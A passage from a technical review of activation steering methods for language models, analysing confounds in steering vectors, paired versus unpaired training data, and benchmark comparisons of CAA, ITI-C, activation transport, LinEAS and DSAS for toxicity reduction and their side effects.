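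*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this by deliberately introducing a confound. The experiment uses ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorts the instructions into five topic groups. One dataset keeps the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size takes about 90% of its examples from a single group. The steering vector is the target concept's average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed data, the vector's score for putting the concept into fluent, relevant answers fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Subtracting the topic direction, which was known in this experiment, raised the score to 0.583, so topic contamination seems to explain nearly all of the loss.

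A common shortcut has the same weakness. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) recommends subtracting the average of the full dataset when matched counterfactuals aren't available. If a share *q* of the dataset shows the behaviour, the result is

*μ*₊ − [*q**μ*₊ + (1 − *q*)*μ*₋] = (1 − *q*)(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the averages with and without the behaviour. This is the ordinary difference of means made shorter. It points in exactly the same direction, so it contains the same proportion of any topic difference.

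### Matched pairs can be confounded too

Writing pairs removes a confound only if the writer holds it constant. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a direction for age in an image generator, computed from prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Steering along it also changed the person's gender. The paper proposes having a language model write balanced pairs and using only the tokens relevant to the concept.

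Some confounds remain even when examples are perfectly matched. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that judge whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, a model succeeds by answering "contradiction" and nearly always fails by answering "entailment". A vector from failures to successes therefore captures a preference for the label "contradiction", whether or not it also captures something about reasoning. Pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same item wouldn't remove this confound, because the labels would still differ. PCA didn't solve the problem, since steering with a principal component cut accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

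Balancing the classes helps here. If the data also includes entailment items, whose correct label is the other one, the label effects cancel in the average. This is the same remedy as alternating the letters in CAA's questions, and it doesn't require pairs.

### Does transport avoid the problem?

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* mentions optimal transport among several approaches to problems related to confounding. Transport avoids some of the damage caused by adding one fixed vector, but it cannot separate toxicity from topic, because it matches the two sets on whatever differs between them.

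In the politics example, 70 of every 100 toxic sentences are political. A perfect match to the harmless set leaves only 20 with political activations, so the later layers receive non-political activations for the other 50. Matching the joint distribution of all the activations wouldn't change this, because the harmless set would still be 20% political.

Linear-AcT can remove more of the topic than a constant shift does. Suppose an activation is 1 for political text and 0 for everything else, and its average has to fall from 0.7 to 0.2. The covariance between the sorted source and target values is 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the source variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Linear-AcT's multiplier is then 0.06/0.21, or about 0.29, and its added term is 0.

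| Sentence | Before steering | After Mean-AcT | After Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Not political | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Linear-AcT leaves the non-political sentence where it was, which is an improvement. But it removes 71% of the political signal from the other sentence, while Mean-AcT removes half. A method that matches the target set more closely also reproduces more closely that set's accidental features.

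LinEAS minimises the same kind of distance, so it has the same problem. Its penalty on the number of edits may drop small accidental differences, but a large difference in topic adds a lot to the loss, so training would tend to keep the edits that reduce that difference. The planted-topic experiment doesn't include Linear-AcT or LinEAS, so the size of the effect for transport is still unknown.

### Balancing unpaired sets

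The simplest remedy is to balance the sets before computing anything. If 700 of 1,000 toxic sentences are political, but only 200 of 1,000 harmless ones are, we could keep 200 political and 300 non-political sentences from each set. Both sets would then be 40% political, and the politics term would cancel. This discards half the data, and someone has to label the topics, but labelling a sentence is much easier than rewriting it. Balanced sets also work for transport, whereas a correction to the finished vector wouldn't. But balancing removes only the confounds that someone thought to label.

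Researchers who write their own data can balance it by design. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) builds a refusal vector by combining each of 100 harmless instructions with each of 100 refusal templates, and again with each of 100 compliance templates, which gives 10,000 examples on each side. Every instruction appears equally often in both sets, so its topic cancels exactly, and no refusal has to be matched to a particular compliant answer. The design does not correct for any differences in length or tone between the two sets of templates.

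Another approach is to clean the direction afterwards. The method proposed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces*, contrastive covariance steering, uses labelled examples of several other concepts to find out which directions are specific to the target:

1. Subtract the mean of all the concepts' averages from every activation.
2. For each concept, measure how much its activations spread out from that common centre in every direction.
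3. Find the directions where the target concept spreads out a lot and the other concepts, on average, spread out little.
4. Keep only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions.

With the skewed data, this vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score with balanced data, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction was only 0.071. This required no topic labels. In a separate test with no planted confound, the same filtering raised CAA's AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points. This could mean ordinary steering data is heavily confounded, although the filter may also help by removing noise.

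The filter needs examples of other concepts to compare against. Adding five to ten of them to the basic negative set improved the results a lot, but going from ten to twenty raised the score only from 0.811 to 0.814. Balancing is probably more practical for a user with only one toxic set and one harmless set.

### Making pairs after the fact

Some methods try to find partners in unpaired data. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* matches nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which finds the right partners in the parking and ferry example. The toxic parking sentence at (6, 1) has a similarity of 0.96 with the harmless parking sentence at (4, 2) and a negative similarity with the harmless ferry sentence at (−2, 4).

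Unlike shuffling, this kind of matching can change the average. Some negative activations are chosen repeatedly and others go unused, which in effect reweights the negative set. If every political toxic sentence were matched with a political harmless one, the harmless side would become 70% political too, and the politics term would cancel. The search runs within small batches to keep a few negative activations from being chosen for every match.

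Matching a toxic activation to its nearest harmless one can leave out some of the toxicity that the vector, computed from their difference, was meant to capture. This happens when the harmless activation is close because its sentence is itself almost toxic, rather than because it shares the topic.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* uses these differences to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each one into a few recurring directions. One test used biomedical answers as the positive set and general instructions as the negative set, and a judge model identified the main concept that steering added to each response. For the ordinary difference of means at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, those concepts ranged from immune signalling to fuel consumption in heavy traffic, and their average similarity was 0.205. For the separate directions, the average was 0.329. An unpaired vector can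 clearly mix several concepts, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from matching rather than from the autoencoder and the later selection of directions.

*IDEEA* (2026) matches groups of activations instead of single ones. It divides each set into the same number of clusters, matches the clusters one to one, and computes a direction from the centre of each negative cluster to the centre of its match. During inference, the method chooses a direction for each token. If the clusters correspond to topics and the matching is right, each direction compares activations on the same topic, even when a topic is much more common in one set than in the other. If a political cluster is matched with a non-political one, the direction between them includes the whole difference in topic.

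Random matching, which Deshpande and colleagues use for toxicity, has none of these benefits. It doesn't harm CAA, but it would work badly for RepE because the principal component would pick up differences in topic.

### What direct tests exist

Shuffling the pairs mathematically cannot change the CAA vector, so an experiment that did only that would be pointless. A useful test has to change which examples are in the data while holding their topics and number constant.

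Deshpande and colleagues come close to this for hallucination and sycophancy, where they split up CAA's pairs and form 128 new ones at random. Most of the new partners come from different questions, so the pairs are less closely matched but cover the same range of topics. The resulting vectors were still of some use. Detectors trained on text steered with them beat detectors trained on text from prompting in 8 of 28 runs for sycophancy and 2 of 28 for hallucination. But the study didn't compare these vectors with vectors from the original pairs, so we can't tell how much, if at all, the split weakened them.

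*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of building the data used to estimate the direction that makes a model decline to answer. Earlier work took unanswerable and answerable questions from separate, existing datasets. As derived above, any remaining difference between such sources can enter the direction. The alternative is to build "slot-flipped" pairs, in which a language model finds the phrase that makes a question unanswerable and replaces it with one that doesn't. "Who won the 2090 World Cup?" might become "Who won the 1930 World Cup?". However, switching to slot-flipped pairs changes the topics, wording and origin of the text as well as the pairing. If the slot-flipped direction works better, a balanced but unpaired dataset might have worked just as well.

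Closer matching may not help either. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that matching the contrast set by topic failed in that setting. The choice of examples does matter a great deal, though. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used one estimator and 256 examples from each of seven datasets, and found that steering success scores on the same model ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the datasets.

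None of these experiments isolates the effect of pairing, and neither does the comparison between ITI and CCS, because their labels differed too. An experimenter could isolate it with CAA's existing data by building one vector from 250 complete pairs and another from the positive halves of 250 questions and the negative halves of 250 different ones. Both would cover the same topics on average, so any consistent difference in how well they steer would come from the precision of the estimates. Braun chose 250 pairs per vector after checking how quickly the vectors converged, so the difference may well be small at that size. Adding a third vector, built from positive and negative texts with unrelated sources, would measure how much confounding harms steering.

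## Toxicity reduction: what the head-to-head tests show

Rodríguez and colleagues ran two broad comparisons of steering methods for toxicity, one for activation transport and one for LinEAS. Their own method came first in the main results of each. The models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), and nearly every method learned from unpaired toxic and non-toxic sentences. The tests are therefore good evidence that unpaired data can be enough to reduce toxicity, but weak evidence on whether paired data would do better.

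### The activation transport test

In the first comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues tested Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT against ITI-C, ActAdd and AurA. They had Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and ran the test five times. They used a RoBERTa-based classifier and, separately, Llama3-8B-instruct to judge whether the continuations were toxic.

AurA, which shrinks the activations that best separate toxic sentences from harmless ones, has no strength setting. The other methods ran at the strength that worked best without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than one point.

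| Gemma2-2B | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (judge model) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 13.43% | 14.69 | 53.0% |
| AurA | 2.12% | 9.04% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 5.36% | 14.90 | 52.6% |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 51.3% |

| Llama3-8B | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (judge model) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
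|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| ActAdd | 5.57% | 15.73% | 9.71 | 65.5% |
| AurA | 1.90% | 8.12% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| ITI-C | 1.60% | 6.53% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

By the classifier's count, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B. ITI-C managed 5.6 and 3.6.

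The least damaging method depends on the measure. On Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT raised Wikipedia perplexity by only 0.23, while ITI-C raised it by nearly the full point allowed. But Mean-AcT lost 1.5 points on MMLU and Linear-AcT lost 1.8, compared with 0.5 for ITI-C. The two transport methods also produced slightly less natural text than ITI-C. Mistral-7B's perplexity on the continuations rose from 6.68 to 7.44 with ITI-C, 7.59 with Mean-AcT and 7.99 with Linear-AcT.

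Among the steering methods, Linear-AcT reduced the variety of the continuations least, though all the reductions were small. Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts repeat one another's phrases, was 0.130 for unsteered Gemma2-2B, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI-C.

AurA removed less toxicity, but on Llama3-8B it still cut the number of sentences the classifier flagged as toxic by two thirds, with no loss on MMLU. That might suit a user who cares more about the model's general abilities than about removing the remaining toxicity.

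ActAdd, the only method in the test that used a contrasting pair, barely reduced toxicity. This is weak evidence against paired data, because ActAdd used only one pair of prompts, while the other methods used hundreds of sentences. CAA would have represented paired methods better, but Rodríguez and colleagues used Mean-AcT as a proxy for it.

### Small counts and two scorers

On Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT and ITI-C differ by about two toxic continuations per run of 1,000, since a rate of 0.54% is about five and 0.74% is about seven. Mean-AcT's results varied by more than that from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. The test clearly separates the top three methods from ActAdd and AurA on this model, but it doesn't establish an order among the three.

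The judge model flagged about three times as many unsteered continuations as the classifier did, and the improvements it measured were smaller. Linear-AcT reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity by a factor of 3.2 according to the judge, compared with 7.5 according to the classifier. On Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT ranked first by the classifier's scores but third by the judge's, behind Mean-AcT and ITI-C.

The scorers may disagree because steering removes open insults, which both detect, more thoroughly than veiled hostility, which only the judge might detect. The judge may also be oversensitive. Without human ratings of the same continuations, we can't tell which scorer is more accurate, so the factor of 7.5 is best read as a result for one classifier.

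### The choice of layer

The main results let each method use its best type of layer. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied the methods to the same layers of Gemma2-2B, the classifier found:

| Layers steered | ITI-C | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.74% | 1.06% | 0.90% |
| Normalisation | 3.08% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Feed-forward | 4.50% | 1.30% | 1.30% |

ITI-C had the lowest toxicity on attention layers, which it was designed for, although the transport methods got slightly better ratings from the judge model there. It did much worse on normalisation and feed-forward layers, and on feed-forward layers it was no better than leaving the model alone. Its best strength was 8 on attention layers, 13 on normalisation layers and 1 on feed-forward layers. Both transport methods worked best at a strength of 1 on all three layer types.

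So the main advantage of transport in this test is that it is harder to set up badly, though a bad choice of layers can still give poor results. On Llama3-8B's feed-forward layers, Mean-AcT lowered toxicity only to 2.10% and cut the MMLU score by 4.6 points, while Linear-AcT lowered toxicity to 2.23% and cut the score by 3.4 points.

### LinEAS with 64 sentences

For the second comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues used much less data, only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic online comments from the Jigsaw collection. They steered Qwen-1.5B, Gemma2-2B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-7B, and averaged the results over four runs. The same RoBERTa-based classifier scored the models' continuations of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and of all 2,546 prompts in the harsher TET dataset.

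The strongest rival was the reinforcement-learning baseline that the scoring classifier had rewarded. The results for Gemma2-2B were:

| Method | Toxic on RTP | Toxic on TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| Prompting | 4.60% | 12.32% | 14.81 | 53.2% |
| CAA, one layer | 4.93% | 14.04% | 14.88 | 51.5% |
| CAA, all layers | 0.80% | 2.44% | 23.52 | 26.9% |
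| ReFT | 2.85% | 11.15% | 19.93 | 49.0% |
| ITI-C | 1.17% | 7.15% | 14.00 | 52.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.83% | 3.47% | 15.38 | 52.6% |

Applying CAA at all layers reduced the MMLU score almost to chance, as it did on DeepSeek-7B, so its low toxicity has little practical value. Among the steering methods that left the model usable, LinEAS performed best, and it did about as well as reinforcement learning.

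TET gives the more reliable comparison because it provokes more toxic text. On TET, LinEAS produced about 102 toxic continuations, compared with 182 for ITI-C and 198 for Linear-AcT. On RTP, LinEAS and ITI-C differed by only about four continuations per run, which is less than ITI-C's own variation between runs.

Results on the other models were less impressive. These are the percentages of toxic continuations on TET:

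| Model | Unsteered | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 6.6 |

On models other than Gemma2-2B, LinEAS removed between a third and a half of the toxicity, while reinforcement learning removed about two thirds to three quarters. Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as often on par with reinforcement learning, which holds for the two smaller models on RTP but only for Gemma2-2B on TET. Some of reinforcement learning's lead may come from learning which toxic text the classifier misses.

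The gap between LinEAS and Linear-AcT was also small on models other than Gemma2-2B. Linear-AcT was slightly ahead on DeepSeek-7B. LinEAS led by 0.65 points on Qwen-7B, which is less than the run-to-run variation in Linear-AcT's score.

Even the large gap on Gemma2-2B depends partly on the choice of layers. LinEAS steered the normalisation layers while Linear-AcT steered the attention layers, and LinEAS edited twice as many activations. When all three methods steered the normalisation layers, TET toxicity was 4.0% for LinEAS, 7.3% for Linear-AcT and 10.0% for ITI-C. The order reversed when all three steered the attention layers, with 7.2% for ITI-C, 7.8% for Linear-AcT and 8.8% for LinEAS.

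However, LinEAS was the most dependable method across layers, lowering toxicity on every model with both types of layer. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered DeepSeek-7B's normalisation layers, RTP toxicity rose from 4.3% to 7.2% with ITI-C and to 5.6% with Linear-AcT, but fell to 2.3% with LinEAS.

### What changes with more data

Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 sentences in each set. On Gemma2-2B, ITI-C now beat LinEAS on every measure:

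| Gemma2-2B, 1,024 + 1,024 sentences | Toxic on RTP | Toxic on TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | 0.30% | 2.68% | 14.65 | 52.0% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.07% | 6.08% | 14.85 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.95% | 3.46% | 15.82 | 51.3% |

ITI-C also had a lower RTP score than the reinforcement-learning baseline, at 0.50%. A classifier with thousands of weights can easily fit accidental features of 64 sentences, so it makes sense that ITI-C improved a lot with more data. LinEAS improved much less on TET, and its RTP score was slightly worse than with 32 sentences per set.

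On the other three models, LinEAS stayed ahead of ITI-C, but Linear-AcT matched or slightly beat LinEAS on TET. In the first version of their paper, Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as far ahead of every other method on TET at this data size, which is inconsistent with their own figures. LinEAS seems to have the greatest advantage when labelled sentences are scarce.

### Was the test fair to CAA and ReFT?

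CAA and ReFT apparently learned from the same separately sampled Jigsaw comments as LinEAS, without the matched pairs and desired outputs they were designed for. Rodríguez and colleagues report that they trained ReFT for ten passes through the data after trying several numbers, but they don't say what output they trained it to produce for a toxic comment. If the outputs were unrelated harmless comments, ReFT had to learn to answer an insult with a sentence about something else, which could explain why it damaged the models so much.

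Rodríguez and colleagues also kept CAA at a strength of 1, while they searched for a good strength for ITI-C. Neither of their two CAA setups gave the method much chance of doing well. Steering one middle layer at that strength barely changed toxicity in any of the four models, and steering every layer was probably too strong.

Shifts added to the residual stream accumulate from layer to layer. If ten consecutive layers should each be shifted by a total of 1, adding all ten CAA vectors produces a shift of 10, because CAA computes each vector from the unsteered model. Linear-AcT and LinEAS are designed to avoid this. Panickssery and colleagues applied CAA to only one layer at a time.

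Noise probably added to the damage. With CAA at all layers, using 1,024 sentences per set raised the MMLU score from 27% to 46% for Gemma2-2B and from 49% to 69% for Qwen-7B. Matched pairs reduce the same kind of noise, so 32 real pairs might have given some of the same improvement. They might not have been enough to fix CAA on DeepSeek-7B, which still wrote nonsense with the larger sets.

The comparison was not entirely fair to ITI-C either. Rodríguez and colleagues ran it at one strength, 0.5, on all four models. It lowered Wikipedia perplexity by 0.8 to 1.3 points relative to the unsteered model in every case, whereas LinEAS raised it on three of the four. Stronger steering might have brought ITI-C closer to LinEAS in reducing toxicity without doing more damage.

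### CAA at a tuned strength

A later paper, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025), varied the strength of CAA, ITI and LinEAS from 0 to 10, a search that CAA had not been given before. It then compared the methods at the lowest toxicity each could reach without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%, relative to the unsteered model. Two members of the group had also worked on LinEAS, so they had no obvious reason to favour CAA.

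The training data consisted of 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives toxicity on TET before and after adding DSAS, the paper's method for steering only when needed.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
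| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

Without DSAS, CAA beat LinEAS on two of the three models and ITI on all three. It stayed within the damage limits, with MMLU scores of 52% on Gemma2-2B and 73% on Qwen 2.5 7B. CAA's collapse in the earlier test therefore came largely from where and how strongly the researchers applied it.

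LinEAS was at a disadvantage in this test because Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered the attention layers, a choice that had doubled LinEAS's toxicity on Gemma2-2B in the earlier comparison, and trained it for 150 steps instead of 1,000. They treat the full curves of toxicity against damage as their main result, and on those they call LinEAS the strongest of the three basic methods. The results suggest that CAA is competitive with LinEAS, but not that it is better.

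*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) closely follows the activation transport test and adds CAA as a baseline. The transport methods removed more toxicity than CAA but had slightly lower MMLU scores. The paper's own method, a version of Mean-AcT with a correction rule borrowed from control engineering, performed best. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports further gains in the same set-up from matching clusters of activations.

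CAA had no matched pairs in the DSAS test, so its good scores are another success for unpaired data. They suggest that a simple difference of means, applied at the right strength, can compete with transport even on 64 sentences.

### Steering only when needed

To leave harmless text mostly alone, DSAS adds a detector to each steered layer. The detector estimates how much a token's activation resembles toxic text, as a number *h* between 0 and 1, and the layer then uses

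new activation = (1 − *h*) × original + *h* × steered

In the earlier worked example, Linear-AcT moved a toxic value from 8 to 4 and a harmless value from 3 to 1.5. If the detector gives the toxic value an *h* of 0.9 and the harmless value an *h* of 0.1, they move to 4.4 and 2.85 instead. The toxic value still gets most of its original correction, while the harmless one hardly moves.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each detector in three steps:

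1. Average the activations over the tokens of each toxic sentence, and do the same for 32 harmless control sentences.
2. Reduce the averages to their five main directions of variation, because a classifier with thousands of inputs could separate 64 sentences by chance.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and use its probability of "toxic" as *h*.

Adding DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine combinations of method and model, within the same damage limits. It often helped about as much as switching from the worst basic method to the best. Other conditional methods were less consistent. CAST, which either steers fully or not at all, cut toxicity to 11.1% on Qwen 2.5 7B, better than LinEAS with DSAS, but only to 14.1% on Gemma2-2B.

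Ordinary steering can disrupt unrelated text. In one example, the researchers used bananas as a harmless substitute for toxic content and steered a model away from them and towards refusals. They then gave it the start of a fairy tale about an old man and his sons. With CAA or ITI, the model drifted into computer code. With DSAS added, it continued with a story about an old man and his children, even at twice the steering strength.

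Here the control sentences closely matched the banana sentences in form. For example, one banana sentence gave the plant's scientific name, and its control gave the scientific name of the domestic cat. The detector could therefore learn to recognise bananas instead of a style of sentence. This is a good use of matched data, and it doesn't require rewriting toxic text because each control only has to be harmless and similar in form.

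Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the detectors together with LinEAS. They added a penalty for changing control sentences,

(1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖steeredᵢ − originalᵢ‖²

which compares each sentence's average activation with and without steering. This supplies the protection for harmless text that LinEAS's own loss lacks. It also gives the training a matched pair for free, because each control sentence is its own partner. The best version reached 0.9% on Gemma2-2B, compared with 2.3% when they added DSAS to LinEAS afterwards. On the two Qwen models, training everything together was no better.

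DSAS does little to correct an insult that the detectors don't recognise, and a single linear classifier may miss toxicity that depends on context. When a layer's data are too poor to separate the two groups, *h* stays near 0.5 and DSAS acts like ordinary steering at about half strength.

### Detoxification with real pairs

Some datasets match toxic sentences with non-toxic versions. ParaDetox is a collection of toxic sentences, each with three non-toxic rewrites by people. *CausalDetox* (2026), which steers selected attention heads, pairs each toxic sentence with one of its rewrites, chosen at random. It also introduces ParaTox, a synthetic set of toxic sentences and non-toxic paraphrases. Both datasets are much closer to the kind of data CAA was designed for than two samples of Jigsaw comments are.

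*DESTEIN* (2024) makes its own pairs:

1. Let a language model write freely, and score the results with Google's Perspective API.
2. Keep the 500 most toxic samples.
3. Ask GPT-4 to rephrase each one with the same meaning in a "non-toxic, respectful, and positive manner".
4. Filter the pairs, and add a cue to each text that marks it as toxic or non-toxic.
5. Average the differences in activations between partners.

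The third step shows how a confound can get into matched data. A bitter complaint about a landlord can be free of abuse without being positive, but GPT-4 is told to make it both. The average difference will then include a shift towards cheerfulness, and a steered model might be worse at writing honest negative reviews. Asking GPT-4 only to remove the abuse would give a cleaner pair. The cues in the fourth step also differ systematically between the two sides, though this may help by strengthening the contrast.

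Feng and colleagues make their comparison fair in a different way, by giving ITI, CAA and their own method the same contrastive pairs. Their test compares methods on paired data and the LinEAS test compares them on unpaired data, but neither keeps the method fixed and changes the data.

ParaDetox would suit the experiment proposed in the last section. CAA could be trained on three datasets that share the same toxic sentences. The first would pair each sentence with its own rewrite, the second with the rewrite of a different sentence, and the third with a harmless Jigsaw comment. Running LinEAS on the same datasets would show whether transport also benefits when the non-toxic examples are rewrites of the toxic ones, even though it ignores the pairing. Each method's strength would need to be tuned separately, under the same limit on damage.

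### Side effects that perplexity and MMLU miss

The toxicity tests use two or three measures of damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used many more in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, both trained to follow instructions. The side effects they measured included losses in fluency, relevance, mathematics and truthfulness, and changes in social bias and in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

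The task was to make the models express 500 assorted concepts, so the results may not carry over exactly to removing toxicity. For each concept, the methods learned from 72 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair answered the same instruction, but only one contained the concept.

Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. Three of the methods, tested on Gemma-2-2B-it in English with 50 concepts, illustrate the trade-off. The scores are changes on a scale from 0 to 2.

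| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The difference of means, the vector CAA computes, did badly on all three measures even though it had matched pairs. Pairs with the same instruction can still differ in length and style, but these results make it unlikely that pairing alone prevents side effects. A-PSR trains its steering directions and adjusts their strength for each token, much as DSAS does. Its answers expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompted answers did, but strayed further from the question. Yang and colleagues found that trained methods generally had better trade-offs than those computed directly from activations.

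The overall comparison gives eleven side effects equal weight, and a user who cared only about fluency or only about bias might rank the methods differently. Prompting did much worse in the LinEAS toxicity test, where an instruction to continue "in a non-toxic way" raised RTP toxicity on three of the four models, including from 3.9% to 6.8% on Qwen-7B. Those models were probably not trained to follow instructions. For a chatbot trained to follow them, a prompt is the first thing to try, and steering has to improve on it.

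Some weak interventions improved scores unrelated to the target concept. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the improvement disappeared or the scores fell. This suggests that the steering directions overlap with those for other abilities, which fits Ong and colleagues' finding that steering one behaviour often changes another.

Side effects can also be worse in languages the user hasn't tested. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B-it at the same strengths on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-of-means steering, the model expressed the concepts about as much as in English, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A toxicity filter tuned on English prompts could have the same problem, and neither English Wikipedia perplexity nor MMLU would reveal it.

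## Does matching the spread of activations help beyond shifting the mean?

A constant shift matches only the average of the target activations, while activation transport is meant to match their spread too. But in the toxicity tests, Mean-AcT, which only shifts activations, did about as well as Linear-AcT, which also rescales them. Matching more than the mean helped a lot with editing facts and reducing gender bias, made little difference to truthfulness, and did worse than a plain shift in two studies from 2026.

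### How much a shift leaves undone

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical argument for shifting only the mean. It was already known that once two sets of activations have the same mean, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than chance. They prove that, among linear maps with an added constant, shifting by the difference in means makes the means match with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

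Any map that matches the means must move the source activations by the difference of means on average. Unequal moves have a larger average square than equal moves with the same average. In the worked example for activation transport, Mean-AcT moves all four values by 2.5, so the average squared move is 6.25. Linear-AcT moves them by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 7.5.

The extra 1.25 is the price of matching the spread. For one activation with bell-shaped distributions, the squared Wasserstein distance always splits in this way:

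distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A shift removes the first term but not the second, which requires rescaling and makes up a sixth of the total in the example. Users could calculate this share before steering. If it is small, Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT will make almost the same edit. But even a small difference in spread could matter, because a model's later layers aren't linear and may respond to differences that a linear classifier misses.

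### Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT on other tasks

Mean-AcT adds concepts best at a strength of about 2.5 instead of 1. Rodríguez and colleagues take this as evidence that a shift is a poorer approximation of the transport map.

A difference in spread could explain the higher strength. Suppose an activation ranges from −4 to 4 in general text and from 2 to 4 in text about football. Linear-AcT moves −4 to 2, the bottom of the football range. Mean-AcT adds 3, which moves −4 only to −1. At strength 2.5 it adds 7.5, which moves −4 to 3.5 but also moves 4 to 11.5, far above the football range.

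However, ITI-C also adds a constant vector, and at its best strength it matched Linear-AcT on this task while producing text that was about as natural. Rescaling therefore doesn't seem necessary for adding a concept, although it makes the best strength easier to predict.

On TruthfulQA, both transport methods worked best at strength 1:

| | Gemma2-2B MC1 | Gemma2-2B MC2 | Llama3-8B MC1 | Llama3-8B MC2 |
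|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 21.1% | 32.8% | 25.5% | 40.3% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.1% | 38.7% | 32.9% | 48.2% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 40.2% | 33.2% | 48.7% |

Linear-AcT's lead in MC1 is about eight of the 817 questions on Gemma2-2B and three on Llama3-8B. The gap on Gemma2-2B is larger than the variation between runs, but the gap on Llama3-8B isn't. Shifting the mean alone gave 81% of Linear-AcT's MC1 improvement on Gemma2-2B and 96% on Llama3-8B.

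### Moving clusters separately

Rescaling may add little because one average and one spread still describe a varied set poorly. Toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity, which may occupy different regions of the activation space. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* introduces a method, CHaRS, that moves such regions separately:

1. Divide the source activations into clusters of similar activations, and do the same for the target activations. Record each cluster's centre and its share of the set.
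2. Compute a transport plan, which sets how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster. The plan favours short moves and must fill every target cluster exactly to its size.
3. For each source cluster, calculate the displacement from its centre to the average of the target centres it is sent to.
4. During generation, move each activation by a weighted average of these displacements, giving more weight to larger and nearer clusters.

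CHaRS can use unpaired data because its transport plan matches clusters instead of sentences. With one cluster on each side, it adds the difference of means.

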